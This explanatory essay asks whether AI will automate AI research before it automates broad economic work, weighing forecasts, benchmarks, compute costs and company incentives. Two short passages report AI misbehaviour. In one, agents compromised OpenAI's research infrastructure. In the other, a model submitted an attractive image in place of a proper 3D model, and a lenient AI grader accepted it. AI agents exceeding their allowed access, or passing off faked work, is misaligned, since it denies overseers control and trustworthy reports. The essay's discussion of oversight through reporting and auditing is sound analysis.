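# Will AI automate research first, or work across the whole economy?

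## What is being disputed, and why does the order matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to do work that people used to do for pay, and researchers, economists and company executives disagree about the order in which it will take over more. Some expect AI to automate research first, especially the research that improves AI itself, and the wider economy to follow. Others expect that by the time AI can replace researchers, it will already be replacing people in most other jobs, and they think this broader change will matter more than the automation of research. Both sides expect the eventual effects to be very large. They disagree partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

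### Tasks, jobs and growth

Economists who study automation usually divide a job into tasks, or units of work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives the example of medical scientists, for whom the occupational survey O*NET lists 14 tasks, including handling toxic materials safely, planning studies of disease, operating electron microscopes, teaching students and writing grant applications. A machine that wrote perfect grant applications would still leave the other 13 tasks to the scientist, which is why automation usually takes over individual tasks before whole jobs.

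Automation in the strict sense means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. If the machine only helps the person do it, that is assistance. The line is hard to draw in practice, and some writers deliberately ignore it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, because the contributions of people and AI systems are hard to separate. A laboratory that is partly automated by this definition might not be automated at all in the strict sense, because people might still do every task with help from AI.

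Research and development (R&D) is organised, paid work to create new knowledge, products or methods in any field. AI R&D is the part that improves AI systems, through work such as collecting training data, inventing algorithms, and writing and debugging code for experiments. AI R&D uses a lot of computing power, or compute, which is also needed to train and run AI systems.

Economists attribute growth in a country's output per worker mostly to two sources. The first is capital deepening, which means that workers have more machines, buildings and software to use. A joiner with a power saw, for example, makes more chairs in a day. The second is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the growth that remains after economists account for the extra labour and capital. A better glue would raise the workshop's TFP, as would a more sensible layout or a more competent manager. R&D raises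 output mainly through TFP, but much of what raises TFP doesn't come from R&D.

Economists measure how much an input matters by its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and all others stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Planes and pilots have an elasticity of substitution far below 1, and below 1 the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other. The planes are then a bottleneck, a task or input that limits the whole process and that nobody can yet automate or expand. Amodei suggests asking which other inputs become scarce once intelligence is plentiful. He lists the speed of the physical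 world, missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics.

### Two pictures of the future

Concentrated automation means that AI takes over most of one kind of work, here R&D or AI R&D, well before the rest. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes this month by month through a fictional company called OpenBrain. In late 2025, OpenBrain trains a model that is good at many things but especially at AI research, because the company wants to outpace its American competitors and China. By early 2026, the model makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Its successor triples the pace in January 2027, and OpenBrain does not release it. By June, the company is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, with hundreds of thousands of AI copies doing most of the work. OpenBrain waits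 until July to sell the public a cheaper model that can do remote office jobs.

A software feedback loop drives the scenario. AI improves AI software, which yields more or better AI researchers, who improve the software again. Some ordinary automation also appears early. In the scenario's late 2026, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. But the research loop is well under way before most other workers encounter a system that could do their jobs.

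The order of events in such a story is separate from its dates. The scenario's authors explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A delay of several years would not change the order.

Many people now call this picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from Amodei. He means millions of copies of a model that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and carries out projects lasting days or weeks on its own. He hopes mainly for research from it, starting with biology and neuroscience. A little over a year later, he turned to AI R&D in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that the loop in which AI helps to build AI had already started at Anthropic, and that one generation of models might be building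 the next without human help in only one or two years. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he knows the work closely and has an interest in how others see it.

The rival view is diffuse automation, in which AI takes over tasks in many sectors at about the same time. Erdil and Barnett, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, expect AI to learn a few more tasks each year, mostly because companies build more compute, and expect businesses of every sort to use these new abilities as they appear. They predict several waves of job displacement before AI transforms science, medicine or the growth rate. They give three reasons: research jobs demand much more than abstract reasoning, R&D has accounted for a modest share of past growth, and a software feedback loop would probably run short of compute for its experiments. They still think economic growth could eventually reach ten times today's rate or more.

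In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, describes a slow version of this that takes decades. AI becomes a little more capable, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the proceeds to become more capable still. He presents this as the view of people who take the bottlenecks seriously. *AI 2027* responds that smarter researchers get more out of the compute they already have.

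### Three claims that people run together

"AI will automate research first" can mean that research is the first work AI will be able to do, that companies will use AI for research first, or that automating research would add more to output than any other use of AI. A small invented economy shows why these claims need to be assessed separately.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, five are researchers, 20 are clerks, and 75 build, nurse, farm, teach and sell. Each non-researcher makes one unit of output a year, and the researchers' discoveries raise everyone's output by 1% a year. An AI system then arrives that can do half of the clerks' tasks from year 1, enough research to double the pace of discovery from year 2, and a fifth of the other 75 workers' tasks from year 6. The clerks work for banks and public offices, which need four years to replace their software and satisfy their regulators.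 All five researchers work for the company that built the AI and uses it for research without delay. Anyone whose tasks the AI takes over finds equally productive work elsewhere.

| Work | Workers | AI can do it from | Employers use AI from | Extra yearly output at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | 20 | year 1 | year 5 | 10 units |
| Research | 5 | year 2 | year 2 | about 1 unit |
| All other work | 75 | year 6 | year 8 | 15 units |

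In this example, AI is able to do clerical work first, companies use it first in research, and it adds most to output among the 75 builders, nurses, farmers, teachers and sellers. That last result depends on the period measured, because the 15 units are a one-time gain, whereas faster discovery compounds. If both gains began on the same day, the economy with faster research would overtake the other after about 15 years, provided the researchers hit no bottleneck. The numbers are made up, and the example is meant to show that the ranking depends on them.

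Erdil and Barnett favour broad automation on all three counts. They grant that a technology that automated all of R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they deny that R&D would be the best use of it.

Their opponents are often answering a narrower question. *AI 2027* is mainly a claim about how AI will be used. In its scenario, OpenBrain uses its models for AI research because it is in a race. In September 2026, a group of 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote that AI R&D may well be automated before most other work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give several reasons. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, which affects what AI can do. Automating it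 would give a company a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own workflows best, which mainly affects where they will use AI. None of this shows that AI research is the use of AI that adds most to output.

Amodei fits the research-first camp less neatly than his phrase about geniuses in a datacenter suggests. He defines these geniuses as able to do anything a person working remotely can do, which includes much more than research. He also chose his subjects for their potential to improve human life directly, rather than for their effect on output. Erdil and Barnett's complaint that he never makes the case for growth through broad deployment is fair, but that wasn't the subject of his main argument.

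Someone can consistently believe that AI companies will automate their own research first and that most of the extra output will come later, from ordinary work. Anyone who believes both still has to say how quickly automating research would lead to that extra output.

### Research in general and research on AI

Many of the arguments are about either R&D in general or AI R&D in particular, and are weaker when applied to the other. For example, the point about digital work and clear measures of success fits AI research better than biology. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Amodei notes that experiments on animals can take months and experiments on people can take years. So we can infer little about how soon AI will run a drug trial from evidence that it is doing well at AI research.

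The feedback loop also applies only to AI R&D. A new vaccine may be very valuable and save many lives, but it does not make the next AI system better at finding vaccines. Figures for how much R&D as a whole has added to economic growth come from decades when no research field could produce its own researchers. They are a reasonable guide to what faster chemistry research might be worth, but a weaker guide to what AI R&D might do if the loop worked.

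The claim that everything else will follow once AI R&D is automated assumes that skill at AI research carries over to other work, and participants in a workshop held by Toner and colleagues disagreed about whether it does. Some thought it self-evident that a system highly capable at AI research would succeed at most other things too. Others expected such a system to need costly new data for each field, or long rounds of trial and error in the physical world. If they are right, an AI company could fully automate its own research and still have little to offer a hospital.

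### What hangs on the order

Erdil and Barnett call diffuse automation "salient" because it would be hard to miss. They argue that forecasters should not assume public opinion will stay as it is until the largest effects arrive, since by then voters will have lived through repeated rounds of job loss. They also expect AI companies to earn more from systems that can operate ordinary office software than from systems that offer biologists laureate-level reasoning, and they advise individuals to plan for years or decades in which machines take over jobs piecemeal. They infer their forecast about voters from the order of events, without polling or a historical case to support it, and they don't say what voters would demand. Still, if they are right about the order, governments and the public would get their warning from employment figures.

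Under concentrated automation, employment figures could look normal throughout. Toner and colleagues describe the possibility that AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside a few companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems are used outside them. Their participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, but most agreed that it was possible and called for preparation now. Companies already take the first steps towards it when they use new models internally before releasing them, as they often do. If a model gives its owner an edge in research, the owner has a reason to hold it back longer, and the gap between what exists and what the public has seen will widen. In *AI 2027*, the President's advisers have some time in May 2027 before further job losses, because OpenBrain has not released its two newest and most capable models. The British government had an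 agreement to see models before deployment, but it learns nothing about these two because OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean only external deployment.

This is why Chan and colleagues put visibility first among their recommendations. They want policymakers to consider making companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast algorithms improve. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, and cite America's nuclear regulator as a model. Some companies publish such figures voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues judge the coverage incomplete and uneven. Toner and colleagues warn that companies already share a fair amount with officials informally, and that strict legal duties might lead them to let their lawyers decide what to share.

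The dispute over whether skill at AI research carries over to other work also matters here. If it carries over easily, large effects outside the laboratory could follow very soon after AI research is automated. If every new field needs fresh data and experiments, there will be a lag, which Toner and colleagues point out governments could use to respond. To do so, governments would have to know that the lag had begun. A ministry that tracked only unemployment would not know, while one that tracked only AI companies might understand what was happening in the laboratories but have no plan for clerical workers. Stronger defences against cyberattack and plans for upheaval in the labour market, both mentioned in the workshop report, make sense whichever order turns out to be right.

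## Is research easier or harder to automate than other work?

Erdil and Barnett argue in an essay for Epoch AI that by the time AI can take over research completely, it will already be able to do most of the work in the rest of the economy. Many people expect AI to automate research early because they think of research as mostly reasoning, which AI systems have become good at. But to do all of a researcher's work, Erdil and Barnett say, AI must also operate ordinary software through its menus and windows, coordinate with colleagues, handle equipment and keep a complicated project on course for a long time, and an AI system with all these abilities could also do most other jobs.

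The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it applies only to the complete automation of research. AI that did four fifths of a researcher's tasks might speed up discovery considerably while still lacking the abilities needed for the rest. The argument doesn't show that this partial automation would have to come after the automation of shops and offices. The second premise also assumes that research requires every ability other jobs do, to at least as high a standard, but a surgeon needs steadier hands than a physicist, and a payroll clerk has to make fewer errors than a theorist.

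Erdil and Barnett also infer where employers will use AI from what it can do. They expect that a broad range of routine jobs will "have already been automated" by the time AI has the full set of research skills, but their premises show at most that AI could do those jobs by then. Employers might take years to hand that work to AI, and AI companies have their own reasons to start with research.

### What research jobs consist of

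The evidence for the first premise comes from the occupational survey O*NET, which lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged whether AI could do each task by abstract reasoning alone, which they define as purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work such as writing reports, coding or proving theorems. They judged that it could do six: standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures, teaching, writing journal articles, writing grant applications, helping officials and companies to develop health standards, and advising physicians and other professionals. The survey also scores each task by its importance to the job, and only the first of these six is among the five most important. The other four are handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning and directing studies of disease, and preparing and analysing tissue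 samples.

Some of these labels are debatable. Erdil and Barnett don't count planning and directing a study as abstract reasoning, although it involves a lot of reading, thinking and writing. They do count teaching, even though that task includes laboratory procedures, which are usually taught at a bench. Medical research clearly involves a lot of hands-on work, but relabeling just two of the less physical tasks, planning studies and developing new methods, as abstract reasoning would raise the reasoning count from six of the 14 tasks to eight, a majority, and from one of the top five to two.

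Weighting each task by its importance score only lowers the share that needs reasoning alone from 43% to 40%. The scores also don't measure how long a task takes. Safe handling of toxic materials has the highest score, but it is mostly a way of doing other tasks properly and doesn't fill a scientist's day. To estimate how much of a medical scientist's week AI could take over, we would need to know how many hours each task takes.

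Erdil and Barnett then extended the exercise to 12 common research occupations. They used GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the tasks into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work or acting independently over many steps. A model's labels are weak evidence for this, because a short task description leaves out much of what the work involves, and the label depends on what the rater assumes about the rest.

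A bigger problem is that all 12 occupations are research occupations. The exercise supports the claim that research is more than reasoning. To show that research is harder to automate than other work, someone would have to label the tasks of bookkeepers, electricians and estate agents by the same rules and compare the results.

### AI research needs no wet laboratory

Testing a new way of training a language model doesn't involve manual lab work such as preparing tissue samples. If AI R&D requires almost no manual skill, an AI system could take it over completely without being able to nurse, cook or lay bricks. Erdil and Barnett's second premise would then cover only the jobs that people do at a computer. Those jobs are a large part of a modern economy, but they aren't "most other jobs" in the sense the argument requires.

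The occupational survey is too broad to show much about what AI research does require. The first task in its closest entry, for computer and information research scientists, is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) proposes a more detailed list, which divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It splits a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. The category "Run", for example, includes monitoring training runs to catch problems as they emerge, keeping large clusters of computers working properly, and keeping the company's models available to customers.

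The writers also rate how far current AI has automated each task, from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

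Tasks within AI research vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small, old language model for a new purpose with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, where there is no clear criterion for success. Existing tests mostly measure work like the first, so a system can do very well on individual tasks and still fall far short of a researcher. Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, to be well below the company's own researchers and engineers.

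Much of Epoch AI's list resembles skilled office work elsewhere. Watching training runs is similar to working in a power station's control room, and every large company has people who keep its computers running. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view for computer-based jobs. An AI system that could do all of the sixty-odd tasks on the list could very probably also do much IT support, project management and report writing. It might need some retraining, since a hospital's computer systems and records differ from an AI company's, but a system that could run five research projects could surely learn to run an ordinary office project.

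Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and any list of human tasks may be a poor guide to how AI systems would do the same work. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, but AI systems might share findings in some other way and never need to write memos. They might also make progress by methods that no human team uses. In both cases the list would overstate how much AI still has to learn. The list could also understate this, because automated research may create new tasks. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically.

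### Why research may tolerate weaker AI

People who expect research to be automated early also argue that, in AI research, software can often run a quick experiment and score the result without human supervision. These scores also help companies train models to do research better, since a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeeded.

People disagree about what makes an article good, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this makes it hard for companies to measure improvements in writing and to train models towards them. Formal mathematics is much easier to check, because software can confirm every step of a proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing.

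Failed attempts also do little harm in much of AI research. A bad idea tried on a small model wastes some computing time. Mistakes in ordinary office work can matter more. In a test described in Epoch AI's article about automating jobs, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, hovered its cursor over the button to publish a post. Clicking it could have sent a post with garbled footnotes to over ten thousand subscribers.

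Research can tolerate many failures because one very good idea can make up for many bad ones. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 ideas, each with an independent 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In payroll, correct payslips don't make up for a wrong one. If another system runs a payroll of 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that the whole payroll is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the research system is more likely to succeed, even though each of its ideas has a 99% chance of failing.

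Real research is harder than this. An AI system's ideas tend to resemble one another, so 100 of them give fewer chances of success than 100 independent tries. Someone also has to recognise the idea that worked. That is easy when a short experiment can test the idea, but one that helps a small model may not help a large one. Deciding whether to try it at full scale takes what researchers call taste, or judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and a wrong decision can waste a very expensive training run. People disagree about how well AI can exercise taste, so Epoch AI divided the tasks that depend on it especially finely.

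The replies therefore work best for the part of AI R&D that has quick, cheap tests. They also apply to some work outside research. A programmer at an insurance company can run automatic tests too, and a designer can throw away 20 bad logos with little harm. If these features are what make work easy for AI, we should expect it to automate parts of research and parts of ordinary work early and at around the same time.

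### How well AI does ordinary computer work

Several organisations have tested AI directly on paid work. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals write 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quotation for a possible client. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the AI system's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. It gives the best result in February 2026 as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, whose work the experts preferred or called a tie in 74% of comparisons.

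AI models have matched human experts on GDPval, a test of office tasks, but the test is not a fair sample of office jobs. Each task comes as one complete instruction with all the necessary files, so the worker never has to find out what the client really wants, hunt through old folders or revise a draft after a meeting. In February, Epoch AI noted that AI's economic effects remained muted despite the models' parity with experts on this test.

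More recent scores don't show how much further AI has come relative to people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 1,866 points, and gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600. It compares models only with one another and doesn't score human professionals.

A test with messier conditions produced much lower scores. For APEX-Agents, the company Mercor asked investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers to devise 480 tasks, and mixed the relevant documents with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham report that the tasks take experts about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval's, yet the best model passed only 30% in February. The clutter may explain some of the difference, but Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for AI, and it grades answers against a list of required facts, not against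 a professional's work.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses larger projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, although half took less than 11.5. Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

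That figure has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The next best model was at 21.3%.

Some of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from better test conditions. The first systems had one hour and at most $30 per project, with little of the relevant software installed. By July, the testers allowed up to 24 hours, provided more than 30 professional applications, and raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also added a second AI agent to criticise each draft. These changes make it hard to say how much of the early rise came from the models. They are less likely to explain the jump from 17.9% with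 Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with its successor.

The projects are also an unusual sample of remote work. Evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening, so the designers chose mostly multimedia projects. They left out physical work, work that required talking to the client, and projects whose success only shows over a long period. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, the 41% figure applies to these projects, not to all remote work. AI does best at sound effects, logos, reports and looking up data. It struggles when many files have to be consistent with each other, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

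The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, but the judge was too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas people accepted 6.25%. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. Because an automatic grader would reward fakes like this, companies will find it harder to improve AI at this kind of work through automated practice.

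### Using a screen and writing code

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Its best-known figures come mainly from software tasks. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that the horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter when a system has to look at a screen and operate it. At the upper end of that range, a five-hour horizon would become three minutes. Both horizons were doubling about twice a year. The gap between them is five to seven doublings, so at that pace screen use would trail the other tasks by about three years.

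AI researchers work largely through code, so this weakness probably matters less for their jobs than for an office administrator's. The writer of Epoch AI's article had a similar experience when testing AI agents on three tasks from their own job in early 2026. One agent rebuilt the web page for a complicated economic model, but with wrong results and missing features. Another drafted an article that still needed rewriting after about forty comments. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One agent struggled even to copy the text, and another invented footnotes. Surprisingly, the writer expected this dull clerical task to take longer to automate than the demanding technical one, giving AI an even chance of managing the web page by late 2027 and the copying by mid-2028. Progress on RLI since then suggests that such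 forecasts may be too cautious.

The three-year lag shouldn't be treated as the general gap between research and ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates on RLI were no lower for projects that took people longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours. How long a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI reasonably well in software, but poorly across the varied work that freelancers do.

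Scores from autumn 2026 are uneven in the same way. The table combines the RLI result above with figures from Scale Labs, which publishes rankings for many tests, and from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Test | Kind of work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Software engineering | 99.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks on a computer | 74.6% |
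| DrugDiscoveryBench | Computational work in early drug discovery | 68.7% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 41.3% |

AI scores higher on the software and science tests than on the business and freelance ones, as the research-first view would predict. But the percentages measure different things. The designers of each test decided how hard to make it, and a drug-discovery task that experts wrote for a test may be much smaller than a week-long animation project. Comparing one model's scores on two tests has the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7% on drug discovery and 20.8% on RLI, but nobody knows what it would score on a 29-hour drug-discovery project for a demanding client.

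The scores support only the claim that AI is further ahead in coding and computational analysis, which make up much of AI R&D, than in most ordinary computer work. This is evidence against the idea that routine jobs must be automated first. But none of these tests covers a whole job, in research or elsewhere. Brand and Burnham expect that people would still plan, delegate and check work even if AI scored perfectly on the tests of ordinary work they reviewed. Erdil and Barnett argue that if the last human tasks in AI research are managing long projects, coordinating people and deciding what is worth doing, then AI that could do them could also do what remains of most other office jobs.

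### Physical work

Manual work is being automated on its own timetable, which matters to both sides of the debate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places not arranged to suit them. The notable exception is self-driving vehicles, which have been deployed on a mass scale and have promising early safety records. Hospital wards and building sites are unstructured in this sense.

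General AI models have recently become much better at controlling robots in simulation. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Because the simulation leaves out problems such as jammed arms and broken glasses, the result is weak evidence about how soon such a system could work safely in a kitchen. But it suggests that progress in general models can carry over to manual skill, which would bring robots sooner if it also held for real machines.

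The shortage of capable robots delays laboratory science as well as manual jobs. A medical scientist's work includes preparing samples and using electron microscopes, and a robot that could do all of it in an ordinary laboratory could probably also stock shelves or work in a canteen. So Erdil and Barnett's prediction that other jobs will be automated no later than research is quite plausible for medicine. AI research and most office work don't have to wait for robots.

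## Why might AI companies automate their own research first?

Even if an AI system could do AI research and other work equally well, its owners would choose which to automate first. The best systems belong to a few companies that do AI research themselves, and these companies have several possible reasons to start with their own research. They also have a strong reason to automate other kinds of work, because they need revenue from customers to pay for their computers.

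### Expensive researchers and expensive AI

Suppose an AI system could do a day's work for either a researcher or a clerk, and that this costs $400 in compute. Replacing a researcher paid $2,000 a day would save a company $1,600, while replacing a clerk paid $200 a day would lose it $200. These numbers are invented, but AI researchers often earn very high salaries, so their work would be among the first worth automating while AI labour was expensive.

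This advantage disappears as AI gets cheaper. If the price fell by 80% a year, it would drop from $400 to $200 in about five months, after which automating the clerk's job would be profitable too.

The actual rate of decline is uncertain. A September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* used five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That rate would cut the clerk's wait to a little over three months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) at equal performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the decline varied by task. A tenfold fall over that period would make the wait about seven months.

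By other measures, the cost of a whole task is falling more slowly, or even rising. New models often use many more tokens to do harder work. For example, the Remote Labor Index's spending limit per project was five times as high for Claude Fable 5 as for the first systems. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. That would cut the cost of the $400 workday to $240, which is still too much to replace the clerk.

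These figures conflict partly because they measure different things. A new AI ability may be expensive when it first appears, but its price then falls quickly. If last year's model can do the clerk's job, it may already be cheap enough. The pay argument therefore applies mainly to work that only the newest models can do.

The incentive to automate research first also lasts longer if compute is scarce. Suppose a company can run only 1,000 AI workdays each day and has enough research to fill them all. If a workday costs $50 to run, using it for research saves $1,950, while using it for clerical work saves $150. However low the running cost fell, the company would not automate clerical work until it had enough AI workdays for all its research.

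Compute was scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold, although the two are hard to compare directly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute is getting cheaper, but usage is growing so fast that total spending keeps rising. In the third quarter, Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals, which it described as significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

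However, AI researchers' salaries alone would not delay the automation of other work for long, because there are too few researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the staff of each leading American AI company in the single-digit thousands, and predicts that their AI workforces will reach hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models. A million artificial researchers would be about 3% of the lowest estimate. But their experiments could use far more compute than running the researchers, which might prolong the compute shortage.

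### What OpenAI spends on its researchers' AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of inference (running trained models) a day. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Both figures are valued at API prices, which outside developers pay. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively.

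This spending grew quickly. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the median researcher's spending stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 a day in June and climbs to about $600 by late August. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October analysis that found the spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

OpenAI still employs these researchers, so AI has to add enough value to their work to cover its cost. Spending $600 a day on AI for a researcher paid $2,000 a day is worthwhile if it makes their work at least 30% more valuable. A clerk paid $200 a day would have to produce four times as much to justify the same spending. High pay is therefore a reason to spend on AI for researchers early, even when it only assists them.

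The $600 is probably more than OpenAI pays to run the agents, since API prices can include a profit. But if customers are waiting to buy the same compute, the API price reasonably measures the revenue OpenAI gives up. The $600 doesn't measure what the agents are worth, because employees who don't pay the bill may use more than they need.

### The value of exceptional ability

An AI researcher who finds a way to train models with less compute can reduce the compute needed for every future training run at the company, whereas a cashier who works twice as fast as a colleague serves about twice as many people. Anthropic calls such discoveries "compute multipliers" in a passage that Willison quotes. With a fourfold multiplier, a company can use 25 units of compute to train a model that would otherwise have needed 100. Multipliers also combine, so two independent twofold improvements would have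 the same effect.

AI companies could save a lot of money by automating their own research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A discovery that cut that spending by 1% would have saved about $90 million in those six months. Few improvements in clerical work could save one company as much.

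But if the best researchers produce most of the progress, an AI researcher of middling ability may add little, and even a thousand copies of it may mostly repeat the same mediocre ideas. This matters less for payroll work, which requires reliability more than exceptional ability. Research might therefore not be fully automated until AI matches the best researchers, but the switch could then be very rapid.

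OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what its agents write. But companies can save a lot by automating the coding and monitoring around those decisions, so they have a reason to automate at least those parts early.

### Fewer legal obstacles

An AI company doesn't need a licensed professional to approve changes to its training code, so it can give that work to an AI agent as soon as the agent is good enough. In many other fields, the law limits this kind of automation. Many countries require a licensed person to prescribe drugs, audit accounts or represent someone in court, even if an AI system could do the work well.

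AI companies can automate their own research without a regulator's permission, which distinguishes it from medicine and law, but not from most office work. A shop can also use AI to write product descriptions without permission, and a bookkeeper can use it to sort receipts. The argument is weaker for other kinds of research, since a pharmaceutical company needs permission to test a drug on people.

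AI companies sometimes restrict their own research for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI's researchers apparently found other uses for most of the compute, so very little can have gone to customers. These figures cover only reinforcement learning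 over one week, but they suggest that limiting research on one model may shift the effort to another.

Future laws could apply to all automated AI research. OpenAI argues that governments should require companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. A reporting requirement would give regulators a reason to examine work that they now mostly leave alone, though it would not stop anyone from automating research.

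### Familiar work and private data

AI companies know how AI research is done, and they have years of private records of code changes, experiments and failures. These records are especially useful for training because they often include the outcome. A company knows whether a change improved its next model, but it rarely finds out whether a customer's sales letter led to any sales.

Coding agents also benefit from access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's staff say that these agents are very good at fixing problems in its research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. An agent that had never seen that infrastructure would have much more trouble.

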